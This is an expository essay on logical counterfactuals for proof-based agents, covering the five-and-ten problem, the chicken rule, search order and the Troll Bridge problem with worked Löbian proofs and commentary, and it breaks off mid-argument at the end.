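# Counterfactual conditionals in decisions when logic already settles the conditional: Troll Bridge and the pricing of "if"

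## Three readings of "if", and agents that act on proofs

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between actions. In most versions, the agent works out what would happen if it took each action and picks the one with the best consequences. Since it will take only one, its conclusions about the others are counterfactual conditionals, claims about what would follow from something that does not occur.

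People can easily reason about what would happen if they took an option they won't take, but this is much harder for an agent that is a computer program and can reason about its own code. The output of a deterministic program is a fact of arithmetic. If the program will output "left", then supposing that it outputs "right" contradicts its source code, and every conclusion follows from a contradiction. Such an agent can therefore prove that an option leads to disaster merely because it won't take that option, and the proof may be the reason it doesn't take it.

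Much of the work on this problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the online forums around it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the goal as a complete definition of a process that takes a description of an environment and an agent inside it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. Nobody would run this process, but writing it down would show that we know what "best action" means. The obvious definition is to compute the utility each action would bring and choose the action with the highest. This leaves the word "would" unexplained, and Soares and Fallenstein found no satisfactory theory of it for a deterministic environment, where the agent selects exactly one action.

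### One choice, three conditionals

A five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill are on a table, and an agent that cares only about money may take one of them. Let a stand for "the agent takes the ten" and o for "the agent gets $10", and suppose the agent will in fact take the five. The sentence "if it takes the ten, it gets $10" has at least three readings.

The material conditional, a → o, is the "if" of elementary logic. It is false only when a is true and o is false. Our agent does not take the ten, so a → o is true, but so is a → "the agent gets nothing", or a → anything else. The material conditional therefore carries no information about the consequences of an action that the agent does not take.

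The counterfactual, C(o | a), is the claim that the agent would get $10 if it took the ten, or the agent's degree of belief in that claim. Here C(o | a) is plainly true and "it would get nothing" plainly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the gap between counterfactuals and plainer conditionals with a well-known pair. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as we know, false. On the most popular philosophical account, a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in the closest possible worlds where its antecedent holds. An older account, the strict conditional, requires the material conditional to hold in every possible world. Both make the conditional trivially true when no possible world satisfies the antecedent, which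 is exactly the situation of a program that supposes it outputs something else. (Conditionals whose antecedent is logically impossible get a section of their own.)

Conditional probability, P(o | a), is P(a and o) divided by P(a). An agent that is unsure which bill it will take can use this formula. If the agent is certain it will not take the ten, P(a) and P(a and o) are both 0, so the ratio is 0/0. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives this division by zero as the first problem that arises when an agent knows its own behavior.

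The two leading decision theories correspond to two of these readings. Writing u(o) for the utility of an outcome and summing over outcomes, they rate an action a by

- evidential decision theory: Σ P(o | a) · u(o), the utility the agent expects on learning that it takes a;
- causal decision theory: Σ C(o | a) · u(o), the utility that taking a would bring about.

In the usual formal version of the causal theory, the agent draws a graph of causes with its own action as a single node, cuts the arrows leading into that node, sets the node to a, and follows the effects forward.

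Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which evidential and causal decision theory recommend different actions. A program that trades on the stock market assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program will refuse. The message explains this rule. Given the message, paying goes with a loss of $100 million and refusing with a loss of $150 million, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But because the researcher can foresee the payment, a program that pays receives the demand in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether there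 is a scandal.

The causal theory also has a bad case, in which two copies of one deterministic program play a Prisoner's Dilemma. They earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Let p be the chance that the other copy cooperates. Causal decision theory holds p fixed while it varies its own action, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Both copies therefore defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 2 each. Many decision theorists accept this as the rational result. Soares and Fallenstein do not, because it is logically impossible for only one copy to defect, and the causal graph leaves that constraint out. The main reason for wanting agents that work out consequences by logic is that a proof would include this constraint automatically.

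If the agent is never certain of its own action, P(o | a) is well defined but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent then expects going right to lead to bad outcomes, because it would be damaged in that case. Demski and Garrabrant comment that something has gone wrong if this reasoning is itself why the agent always goes left.

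The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing a related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, asks why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes the ten, which is a contingent claim because there could be such agents. This removes the contradiction, but the agent must stop holding fixed what it knows about its own program. The cosmic-ray problem may then return, because what goes along with being a different kind of agent may differ from what would result from taking the other bill.

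### What a proof can establish about "if a, then o"

From here on, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can prove things about the agent and its surroundings because statements about what a program outputs translate into statements about numbers. Let a be an action and o an outcome the agent would like. A proof in PA can count against "if a, then o" in three ways that are easy to confuse.

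1. PA refutes a → o outright. By the truth table, a → o is false only when a is true and o is false, so this amounts to a proof of "a and not-o". The agent takes the action and the outcome fails.
2. PA proves a → not-o. This rules out o on the supposition of a, and by itself leaves open whether the agent takes a.
3. PA proves not-a. Then a → o and a → not-o are both provable, since a false antecedent makes every material conditional true. The converse holds too: from a → o and a → not-o together, not-a follows.

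If the agent does not take action a, both a → o and a → not-o are true, so a proof of a → not-o does not refute a → o.

What should such proofs do to the counterfactual? Almost any theory will accept that a counterfactual about an action the agent does take must match what happens. Abram Demski states this rule in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) as the axiom that C(o | a) and a together imply o. An agent can therefore test C(o | a) against experience by doing a.

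The minimal rule settles the case of outright refutation, where a is true and o is false. If C(o | a) held, the rule would yield o, so C(o | a) is false. The same argument applies when PA proves a → not-o and the agent takes a. But when the agent does not take a, one of the rule's two premises is missing, so the rule allows C(o | a) to be either true or false. If PA proves only truths, then whenever it proves not-a, the agent does not take a, and the rule does not determine C(o | a).

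The table compares this with conditional probability for an agent that respects logic, meaning one that assigns probability 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every refutable one.

| PA proves | Material conditional a → o | Probability of o conditional on a | Counterfactual, under the minimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and not-o | false | 0 | false |
| a → not-o | true if the agent does not take a | 0, or undefined if P(a) is 0 | false if the agent takes a, otherwise open |
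| not-a | true | undefined | open |

Nobody disputes the first row, but there is disagreement about the other two when the agent doesn't take the action. A proof of a → not-o makes P(a and o) equal 0, so the conditional probability of o given a is also 0 wherever the ratio exists. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues, by contrast, that an agent may have proved that an action is bad and still expect, without breaking any rule of logic, that it would be good.

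### Provability and Löb's theorem

To see how an agent comes to prove such things about itself, we need a little provability logic. Write □X for "PA proves X". A proof is a finite string of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so □X is itself a sentence of arithmetic that PA can reason about. Three facts suffice:

- if PA proves X, then PA proves □X;
- PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y);
- PA proves □X → □□X.

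Everything PA proves about the numbers is true, but PA does not prove □X → X (if PA proves X, then X) for every X. By Löb's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, PA proves □X → X only in the trivial case where it already proves X.

The proof is short. Suppose that PA proves □X → X. By a standard construction due to Gödel, there is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → X, which roughly means "if this sentence is provable, then X". PA can then derive the following.

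1. □L → □(□L → X), from the equivalence and the first two facts.
2. □L → (□□L → □X), by the second fact again.
3. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
4. □L → □X, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □L → X, from line 4 and the supposition.
6. L, because L is equivalent to line 5.
7. □L, because PA has now proved L.
8. X, from lines 5 and 7.

PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and Arbital's *Löb's theorem* shows that it is the special case where X is "0 = 1".

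Löb's theorem matters for decision theory because it makes some sentences self-fulfilling. Suppose that a proof of X would lead the agent to act in a way that makes X true, and that PA can verify this from the agent's code. Then PA proves □X → X, so by Löb's theorem it also proves X, even if there is no other reason to expect X. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed.

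### An agent that acts on proofs

A proof-based agent evaluates actions by searching for proofs of what they lead to. Let A be the agent's program and U the program of its world, which contains A somewhere inside it and returns a utility. (A standard programming trick, quining, lets a program refer to its own full text.) In outline:

```
A():
    for each available action a:
        search for a number u such that
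            PA proves "A() = a → U() = u"
    return the action with the highest u found
```

The design grew out of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first proposed. A UDT agent chooses as though it were setting its algorithm's output everywhere that algorithm runs. Versions written in provability logic, the modal logic of □, are called modal UDT (MUDT).

An agent that acts on proofs doesn't need to be told where in the world it is, which is the great attraction of this approach. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein run a version of it on the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. PA proves from the code that if A outputs "cooperate", the utility is 2, and that if A outputs "defect", it is 1, so the agent cooperates. The proofs account for the opponent running the same program, so the agent needs no causal graph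 or separate method for finding copies.

The pseudocode shows the weakness. The agent needs to predict what would happen if it took an action, but it searches for a proof of a material conditional. Requiring a proof makes this a strict conditional, with "PA proves" in place of "necessarily", so it is vacuously true whenever PA proves that the agent will not take the action.

### The five-and-ten problem

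The table with the two bills is the standard demonstration. Demski and Garrabrant use this agent and this world:

```
A():
    search for a long time for proofs of
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        with x and y drawn from 0, 5, 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5: return 5
```

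With enough search time, the agent always takes the five, although one would expect it to find no proof that five beats ten and so take the ten by default. Let S be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)".

1. Suppose that PA proves S.
2. Then the search, if it runs long enough, finds a proof with x > y, and A returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of S true.
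4. A does not return 10. So "A() = 10" is false, and "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is true as a material conditional. That is the second half of S.
5. So if PA proves S, then S. Lines 1 to 4 relied only on the text of the two programs, and PA can carry them out as well. PA proves □S → S.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
7. The search finds a proof, and A returns 5.

This derivation contains no mistake. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true in the material sense because the agent takes the five, and the agent takes the five because it proved that sentence. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an action has a bad result, which exists only because the agent will not take the action. PA also proves A() = 10 → U() = 10, directly from the code of U. From these two sentences, PA proves that A does not return 10. More thinking will not help the agent,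 because it has no false belief to discover, and experience will not correct it, because it never takes the ten.

The forum post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that such an agent is not really trying to maximize anything, because its programmer has hard-coded a search for one arbitrary statement and the action to take if it is proved. The objection has some merit. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they "slightly cheated" by making five the response to a proof and ten the default. An even-handed agent would accept any proof about the consequences of its actions and then take whichever action the proof showed to be better. If it checked short proofs first, it would take the ten, because the legitimate proofs about such a simple world are very short.

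But this depends on the world being simple. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from another program, Q, and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows some action to be best, the agent takes that action. Action 1 yields 5 and anything else yields 10. Q searches for a proof of the sentence "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". If that sentence has a proof, Q finds it, the agent takes action 1, and the sentence is true; by Löb's theorem, then, it has a proof. The agent therefore gets only 5, even though it checked the proof and the proof is valid. Suppose the branch of the world program that yields 10 also contains a long computation. A proof that the other action yields 10 has to work through the whole computation, but the spurious proof can skip it because it treats that branch as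 never reached. The spurious proof can easily be the shorter of the two, in which case a seemingly sensible preference for short proofs will select it. Slepnev adds that if the long branch yielded 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof, and an observer who saw only its behavior would have no reason to worry.

The agent is vulnerable because it compares actions. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein contrasts it with a design by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that takes an action only after proving that the action achieves a fixed goal, such as a utility of at least 7. That agent needs only the conditional about the action it takes. Because that conditional's antecedent is true, a vacuous proof cannot mislead the agent. It loses this protection once it has a fallback option and looks for something better. If the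 fallback is the ten, the agent may prove that the fallback yields 1 and take the five, which makes the claim about the fallback vacuously true. Realistic agents are more likely to seek improvements than to prove that they have found the optimum, so giving up on full maximization does not avoid the problem.

### The chicken rule

The first general remedy appeared in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which credits the basic idea jointly to Vladimir Nesov. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that answers correctly whether a given program ever stops, and therefore whether a given sentence has a proof at all. With that, the agent does three things in order:

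1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". If PA proves that the agent will not take an action, the agent takes it. Nesov explained in the comments that in April of that year he had reached an explicit form of the rule, which is to immediately perform any action that implies absurdity.

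In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves A() = 10 → U() = 10 from the code of U. If PA also proved A() = 10 → U() = 0, it would prove A() ≠ 10. Step 1 would then make the agent return 10, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, there is no spurious proof about the ten. The agent finds the correct values and takes the ten. Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if the agent will leave a second box, holding $1,000, untouched. The same argument shows that the agent takes only the closed box.

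The chicken rule prevents a proof of not-a for any action a the agent could take, so no conditional about an action can be proved vacuously. If PA is sound, the rule never fires, and having it in the code is enough to prevent these proofs.

But PA cannot prove that the rule never fires. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including A() ≠ a, and the rule would fire. A proof in PA that the rule never fires would therefore give a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. If we trust PA, we can reason from outside it that the agent will never act on step 1, but the agent has to allow for the possibility that it will.

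Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, lists further complaints. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and an agent that could edit its source code might not keep the rule. The rule also does not carry over smoothly to probabilities. In one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, instructing the agent to take any action with probability 0 may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

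A related but looser probabilistic method makes the agent occasionally take each action at times it cannot predict. Demski and Garrabrant suggest implementing this as "if the agent is too sure about its action, it takes a different one". Over many similar choices, the agent then gets real data about every option. But it learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. Their example is an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. Stealing as a rare random deviation might go unpunished, but an applicant with a policy of stealing would not get the job.

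### The order of the search

The other remedy changes no rule about self-prediction. It only fixes the order in which the agent looks for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein's version of the proof-based agent goes through outcomes from best to worst:

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "A() = a → U() = o": return a
return a default action
```

Suppose PA proves that the agent will not take some action a. Then PA also proves that "A() = a" implies every outcome, including the best one on the list. The search finds that implication in its first round, so it must return either a or another action that provably leads to the best outcome. If it returned a, PA would have proved a falsehood. Since PA is sound, either the agent gets the best outcome, or there is no action PA proves it won't take and every proof it finds is genuine. Soares and Fallenstein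 credit the argument to Benson-Tilsen.

Checking good outcomes first keeps vacuous proofs from counting against an action, though it doesn't eliminate them as the chicken rule does. A provably false antecedent implies good outcomes as readily as bad ones, so the agent will find a proof that the action leads to a good outcome before it finds one that the action leads to a bad outcome.

Benson-Tilsen shows how much this matters. The agent in that paper searches, for each action, through possible utilities in a set order, records the first one that PA proves, and takes the action with the highest record. Suppose that, for the two bills, the search for the five starts with 5 and the search for the ten starts with 0. If PA proved A() ≠ 10, the agent would record 0 for the ten, because the first implication it checks would be vacuously true. It would record 5 for the five and take the five, so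 A() ≠ 10 would be true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A() ≠ 10, and the agent takes the five. Now suppose both searches start with 10 and ties go to the ten. If PA proved A() ≠ 10, the agent would record 10 for the ten and take it, contrary to the proof. So PA does not prove A() ≠ 10, and the agent takes the ten. The world and the rest of the agent's code are the same in both cases.

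The harmful version requires the agent to know its own search order. To conclude that the agent acts on a proof that the ten yields 0, PA has to establish that the search reaches this proof before any proof that the ten yields something else. Benson-Tilsen marks these steps in the derivation and notes that they cannot always be available, because the same reasoning would then prove that the agent also takes the ten, a contradiction. They are available when the agent has a halting oracle and a known search order. Benson-Tilsen proves that, given only the possible actions and outcomes, an agent of this kind can guarantee the best result only by starting the search for every action at a value at least as high as anything attainable. If the search for some action starts lower, there is a possible world in which that action is best and the agent never takes it. Benson-Tilsen regards starting at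 the top as another form of the chicken rule, since if the agent provably avoided an action, it could prove that the action yields the top value and would therefore take it.

Both devices are limited because they rely on the agent reasoning about itself, so that a proof of "the agent will not do a" would change what the agent does. Soares and Fallenstein apply the best-first search to a different program, which always outputs Low but might have output High, Med or Low for utilities of 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this program does not output Med, so it also proves that Med implies a utility of 3. If the search considers Med before High, it returns Med as the program's best available action. The error doesn't affect the program, which outputs Low regardless, but a definition of "best available action" ought to get this right. Soares and Fallenstein take the error as a sign that provable implication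 may not be the correct account of what would happen.

A proof-based agent with strong enough axioms obtains the best possible outcome on any problem where the payoff provably depends only on the action, and not on how the agent arrived at it. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that adding a sufficiently strong assumption of consistency to PA is enough. This optimality result should hold both for agents that play chicken and for agents that search from the best outcome down.

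Neither remedy helps when PA proves a → not-o without proving not-a. The chicken rule does not apply because PA has not refuted the action, and the best-first search skips the action because PA has not proved that it leads to a good outcome. This cannot happen with the two bills, because the world's code pays $10 for taking the ten, so any proof to the contrary would also refute the action. It can happen when the payoff depends on why the agent acted, as in Troll Bridge.

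## Troll Bridge for an agent that acts on proofs

Sam Eisenstat found the first clear example of an action that PA proves to be bad without proving that it won't be taken. He published it as *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, in reply to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that some counterfactuals could be read off the lengths of proofs, nicknamed the "trolljecture". According to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, Eisenstat also found a counterexample to a repaired version of the conjecture.

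### Eisenstat's example

The world and the agent are both very short programs:

```
U():
    if A() = 1 and PA is consistent: return 10
    if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent: return 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10": return 1
    otherwise: return 2
```

Action 2 clearly yields 5, so the agent only needs to search for a proof that action 1 yields 10. This makes it a simplified version of the best-first search, with the same protection against spurious proofs.

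PA proves that action 1 yields 0, although anyone who trusts PA would say that it yields 10. Here ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ means "PA is inconsistent". The proof in PA goes as follows.

1. Suppose that A() = 1.
2. The agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds, so □(A() = 1 → U() = 10).
3. PA can check any proof that exists, so PA also proves that the search succeeds. Given the agent's code, PA then proves that the agent takes action 1: □(A() = 1).
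4. From lines 2 and 3, □(U() = 10).
5. By the code of U, action 1 pays 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves its own consistency.
6. By Gödel's second theorem, which PA can itself prove, PA is inconsistent.
7. Therefore U() = 0.

Eisenstat's own derivation instead adds to PA the assumptions that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0, and shows that the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. The enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 0.

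The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, because it would take action 1 only if PA were inconsistent. The agent also takes the smaller payoff in the five-and-ten problem, but there PA proves that the agent does not take the ten, so the claim that the ten yields nothing is vacuous. Here PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the search would succeed and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. PA cannot rule out this case because it cannot prove its own consistency. It does prove that the agent takes action 1 if and only if PA is inconsistent.

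If provable implication is the right account of "what would happen", then if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. Eisenstat finds both conclusions intuitively wrong. Someone might reasonably assign some probability to each payoff, but it is surprising for a theory of counterfactuals to be certain of the less plausible one.

Eisenstat traces the trouble to the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "the search succeeded", which is line 2 above. The search causes the action, so this step reasons backward from an effect to its cause. The inference is logically valid. But causal decision theory cuts the arrows leading into the action precisely to prevent inferences of this kind, and Eisenstat notes that logic has no good equivalent of that operation. (The example also works when the agent searches only proofs up to some maximum length.)

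### The bridge and the proof

The problem became better known through a version with a story. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents this version and credits the results to Eisenstat and, tentatively, the story to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to get across a river. It can use a bridge or take a worse route through the stream. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and avoiding the bridge 0.

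```
U():
    if A() = cross and PA is inconsistent: return -10
    if A() = cross and PA is consistent: return 10
    otherwise: return 0

A():
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 10": return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 10": return stay
    if PA proves "A() = cross → U() = 0": return cross
    if PA proves "A() = stay → U() = 0": return stay
    otherwise: return stay
```

This agent compares both actions and looks for the best outcome first. Let B be the sentence "A() = cross → U() = −10". The following argument takes place inside PA.

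1. Suppose □B: PA proves that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0.
4. Either result conflicts with line 1. PA therefore proves two incompatible things about crossing, and so it proves that the agent does not cross: □(A() ≠ cross).
5. A false antecedent implies anything, so PA also proves "A() = cross → U() = 10". PA can verify that this proof exists, and the first line of the agent's code says that the agent crosses if it does. So □(A() = cross).
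6. From lines 4 and 5, PA is inconsistent: □⊥.
7. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
8. Lines 2 to 7 show that, given □B, crossing yields −10. So PA proves □B → B.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent now has a proof that crossing yields −10 and a proof, directly from the code of U, that staying yields 0. If PA is sound, the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff for either action, so it stays.

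*Troll Bridge* goes directly from line 3 to line 6 on the basis that PA has proved two different utilities for crossing. That isn't enough to justify the step, because both proofs suppose that the agent crosses. Together they show only that the agent doesn't cross, which a consistent theory can prove about a program. The contradiction arises because this agent crosses whenever PA proves that it won't. A commenter on the post worked out the missing step, line 5, which depends on the same feature of the best-first search that protects the agent from spurious proofs.

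The order of the suppositions also matters. The published proof supposes first that the agent crosses and then that PA proves B, and it applies Löb's theorem while the supposition of crossing is still open. A commenter named Stuart pointed out that this step is not valid in general, because it assumes that if PA proves Y → (□X → X), then PA proves Y → X. Let Y be the sentence □X → X. Then Y → (□X → X) is trivially true, so PA would have to prove (□X → X) → X for every X. When X is ⊥, this is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", which PA doesn't prove if it is sound. The numbered proof above avoids the problem by supposing □B first, so that no supposition is open when it applies Löb's theorem. Demski uses this order in later versions of the argument.

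### What is wrong with staying off the bridge

Demski does not object to the agent's choice. Crossing is safe only if PA is consistent. The agent acts only on what it can prove, and it cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it has to stay off the bridge.

The objection is to the agent's reason for staying. It stays because it has a proof that the bridge would explode if it crossed, not because it found no proof either way and took the safe option. Demski thinks the agent should arguably be uncertain about whether the bridge would explode, and that it reasons as if it could control whether PA is consistent.

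In this version of the problem, the troll checks only whether PA is consistent, which is a fact of arithmetic. A program consisting only of the instruction "return cross" would get 10. So in a sense the agent could cross safely, and it is confident otherwise only because of an argument about what its own crossing would reveal.

One commenter asked in what sense the agent thinks it controls anything. Suppose someone would jump off a roof only after proving, falsely, that jumping was wise. Does this person choose whether to be insane by deciding whether to jump? Demski replied that the agent doesn't need any opinion about causes. It chooses between actions by looking at what they imply, and crossing implies that PA is inconsistent. Causal decision theorists similarly complain that evidential decision theory treats a correlation as an effect, and evidential decision theorists also reject that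 description.

The comparison with evidential decision theory extends to the Smoking Lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people inclined to smoke and also likely to get cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the usual telling, evidential decision theory recommends not smoking, because smoking is a sign of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, since it would lead the agent to cross and the troll to blow up the bridge. Demski, who is generally dissatisfied with how the original is set up, calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". A proposed explanation for the likeness is that the proof-based agent and the evidential agent both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows, as if they had observed themselves taking it.

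Another commenter thought this reasoning was right for an outside observer. Someone who has read the source code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding what to do, so it should consider only the effects of its action. Demski agrees, and Eisenstat's diagnosis is the same. The commenter who had asked about the roof suggested accepting only proofs about utility that never reason from an effect to its cause. PA would need added structure to record which facts cause which, and the commenter did not give a worked-out version.

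One argument against banning such inferences altogether uses a bridge that is safe if and only if PA proves that it is safe. An agent might reason, "If I cross, I must have proved that the bridge is safe, so it is safe." This inference from the action back to the proof seems fine. The reply is that the agent doesn't need it. PA proves that if the bridge's safety is provable then the bridge is safe, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the bridge is safe, without using any premise about the agent's action.

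### Does the result depend on how the agent is written?

Stuart also objected that the proof depends too much on the agent's code. If the last line of the code said "cross" instead of "stay", the agent might cross without having proved anything good about crossing, and line 3 of the proof would fail.

This change makes no difference to the five-line agent above. PA proves from the code of U that staying yields 0, so the agent never reaches the fifth line. Stuart proposed a more general search through all utilities from highest to lowest, but Demski gave essentially this answer and Stuart accepted it.

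The objection does work against Eisenstat's two-line agent. If its default is action 1, it always takes action 1 and gets 10. Demski replies to such cases that it would be worrying if an agent reasoned sensibly only with the right default, since nobody has a rule for choosing the default in advance. He adds that the troll could also blow up the bridge whenever the agent reaches its last line. Demski had not checked this variant in detail, and concedes that the agent in it no longer seems to control the consistency of PA. The remaining complaint is that the agent expects an explosion because of a circular argument.

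The adapted troll is less convincing than the original. If we make the same change to Eisenstat's example, so that action 1 also pays 0 whenever the agent takes it by default, a successful search would again lead PA to prove its own consistency. The search therefore fails, and the agent takes action 1 by default and gets 0. The prediction that action 1 pays 0 is now correct, so it is hard to fault the agent for making it.

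A more important detail of the code is the order in which the search considers the two actions. The proof depends on this order, though Stuart and Demski both treated it as unimportant. Swapping the first two lines of the agent would make it look for a proof that staying yields 10 before a proof that crossing does.

1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove that staying yields 10, and the agent would stay.
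2. So if the agent crosses, PA is consistent, and crossing yields 10. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "A() = cross → U() = 10".
3. Could the agent stop earlier, because PA proves that staying yields 10? PA also proves that staying yields 0, so it would then prove that the agent crosses. By line 2 it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.
4. The agent therefore moves on to its second test, finds the proof from line 2, crosses, and gets 10.

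The swapped version keeps the troll, the payoffs and the logic, and changes only what an inconsistent PA would make the agent do. In the original version, an inconsistent PA would send the agent onto the bridge, so crossing is a sign of inconsistency, but in the swapped version it would keep the agent off, so crossing is a sign of consistency. Benson-Tilsen found the same sort of sensitivity in the case of the two bills, where the search order decided which bill the agent took.

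So the logical Troll Bridge defeats only those proof-based agents that would cross the bridge if their logic were inconsistent. This helps little in designing such an agent, because the choice of which of two equally good-looking proofs to search for first is arbitrary. The swapped order would presumably fail in a mirror-image problem where the troll guards the other route.

### Is the reasoning sane after all?

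Several commenters defended the agent. One summarized its reasoning: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved that I am consistent, which means I am inconsistent, and so the bridge will blow up. This doesn't sound unreasonable, and it follows Eisenstat's derivation almost step for step.

Demski agrees that it is not obviously pathological, and answers with an example from chess. A player can move the queen into danger and force checkmate in four moves. The player thinks, "Only bad players put their queen in danger. A bad player would botch the checkmate. So if I make this move, I'll botch the checkmate, and I'd better not make it." The mistake is to treat the supposed move as evidence about the player. The player supposes the move to find out whether it is good, and should settle that before concluding anything about what sort of player would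 choose it. Otherwise the reasoning can become circular, with the player avoiding a move only because it looks insane, and the move looking insane only because the player avoids it.

The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that a player who has evidence for the checkmate but no proof may be right to trust a general rule against sacrificing queens. A player whose skill varies from day to day may also be right to be wary of moves that look especially good to people who are playing badly. Demski conceded both points, and agreed that it makes sense to expect more bad moves after making one that looks bad. But Demski still rejects circular reasoning in which the move looks bad only because bad moves would follow it, and bad moves would follow only because it looks bad.

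Demski is unsure whether Troll Bridge is such a circle for the proof-based agent. That agent has a reason for caution that does not depend on the Löbian proof. Nobody can prove in PA that the bridge is safe, so an agent that insists on proof would cross only if something had gone wrong. That makes it more like the cautious chess player. This reason does not apply to an agent that can weigh probabilities, since it could cross as a calculated risk, and Demski considers that case more damaging.

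Another defender was willing to say that the agent controls whether PA is consistent, because if its source code implied that it wouldn't do something and it then did it, PA would be inconsistent. Likewise, if you saw a rolling ball both stop and keep rolling, your logic would be inconsistent. Your only reason for thinking you could never see this is that it would be a contradiction, but an agent that relies on PA cannot rule out that PA contains one.

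Demski's answer distinguishes the consistency of the world from the consistency of PA. PA proves every statement of the form "not both X and not-X", including that the ball does not both stop and keep rolling, but it does not prove that no string of symbols encodes a proof of a contradiction. An agent using PA can therefore be certain that the world is consistent without being able to settle whether PA is. Demski does not find it absurd in itself that an agent could make PA inconsistent by doing what PA proves it won't do. The remaining objections are that the agent's certainty of an explosion seems to have no support except itself, and that agents who reason this way do badly.

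Some proponents of proof-based decision theory told Demski that it makes perfect sense for the agent to believe it controls whether PA is consistent, and that Troll Bridge is therefore an unfair problem. Demski agrees that whether Troll Bridge counts against the proof-based agent depends almost entirely on whether this belief is unreasonable.

This is hard to settle by looking at the proof, because both sides agree that every step is valid. They disagree about whether what logically follows from an action is a good guide to what would happen if the agent took it. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* later took the view that it is not, and blocked the argument by letting an agent cross even after proving that crossing is bad.

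### May one suppose a contradiction?

A more basic objection is that the proof should not use an inconsistency to draw a conclusion about the bridge. If PA is consistent, the agent would never cross after proving that crossing yields −10, so lines 1 and 2 of the proof cannot both be true. The proof derives the inconsistency by assuming both.

But logic allows any supposition, as long as the conclusion stays conditional on it. To show that X implies not-not-X, one supposes X, then supposes not-X, and notes the contradiction. Banning suppositions that conflict with earlier ones would rule out this proof and much ordinary mathematics.

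The objection has a sharper form. If the method were sound, it would seem to prove far too much. Replace "U() = −10" with "1 = 2":

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing implies 1 = 2.
2. Suppose the agent crosses.
3. Then PA is inconsistent, so 1 = 2.
4. So if PA proves that crossing implies 1 = 2, then crossing does imply 1 = 2.
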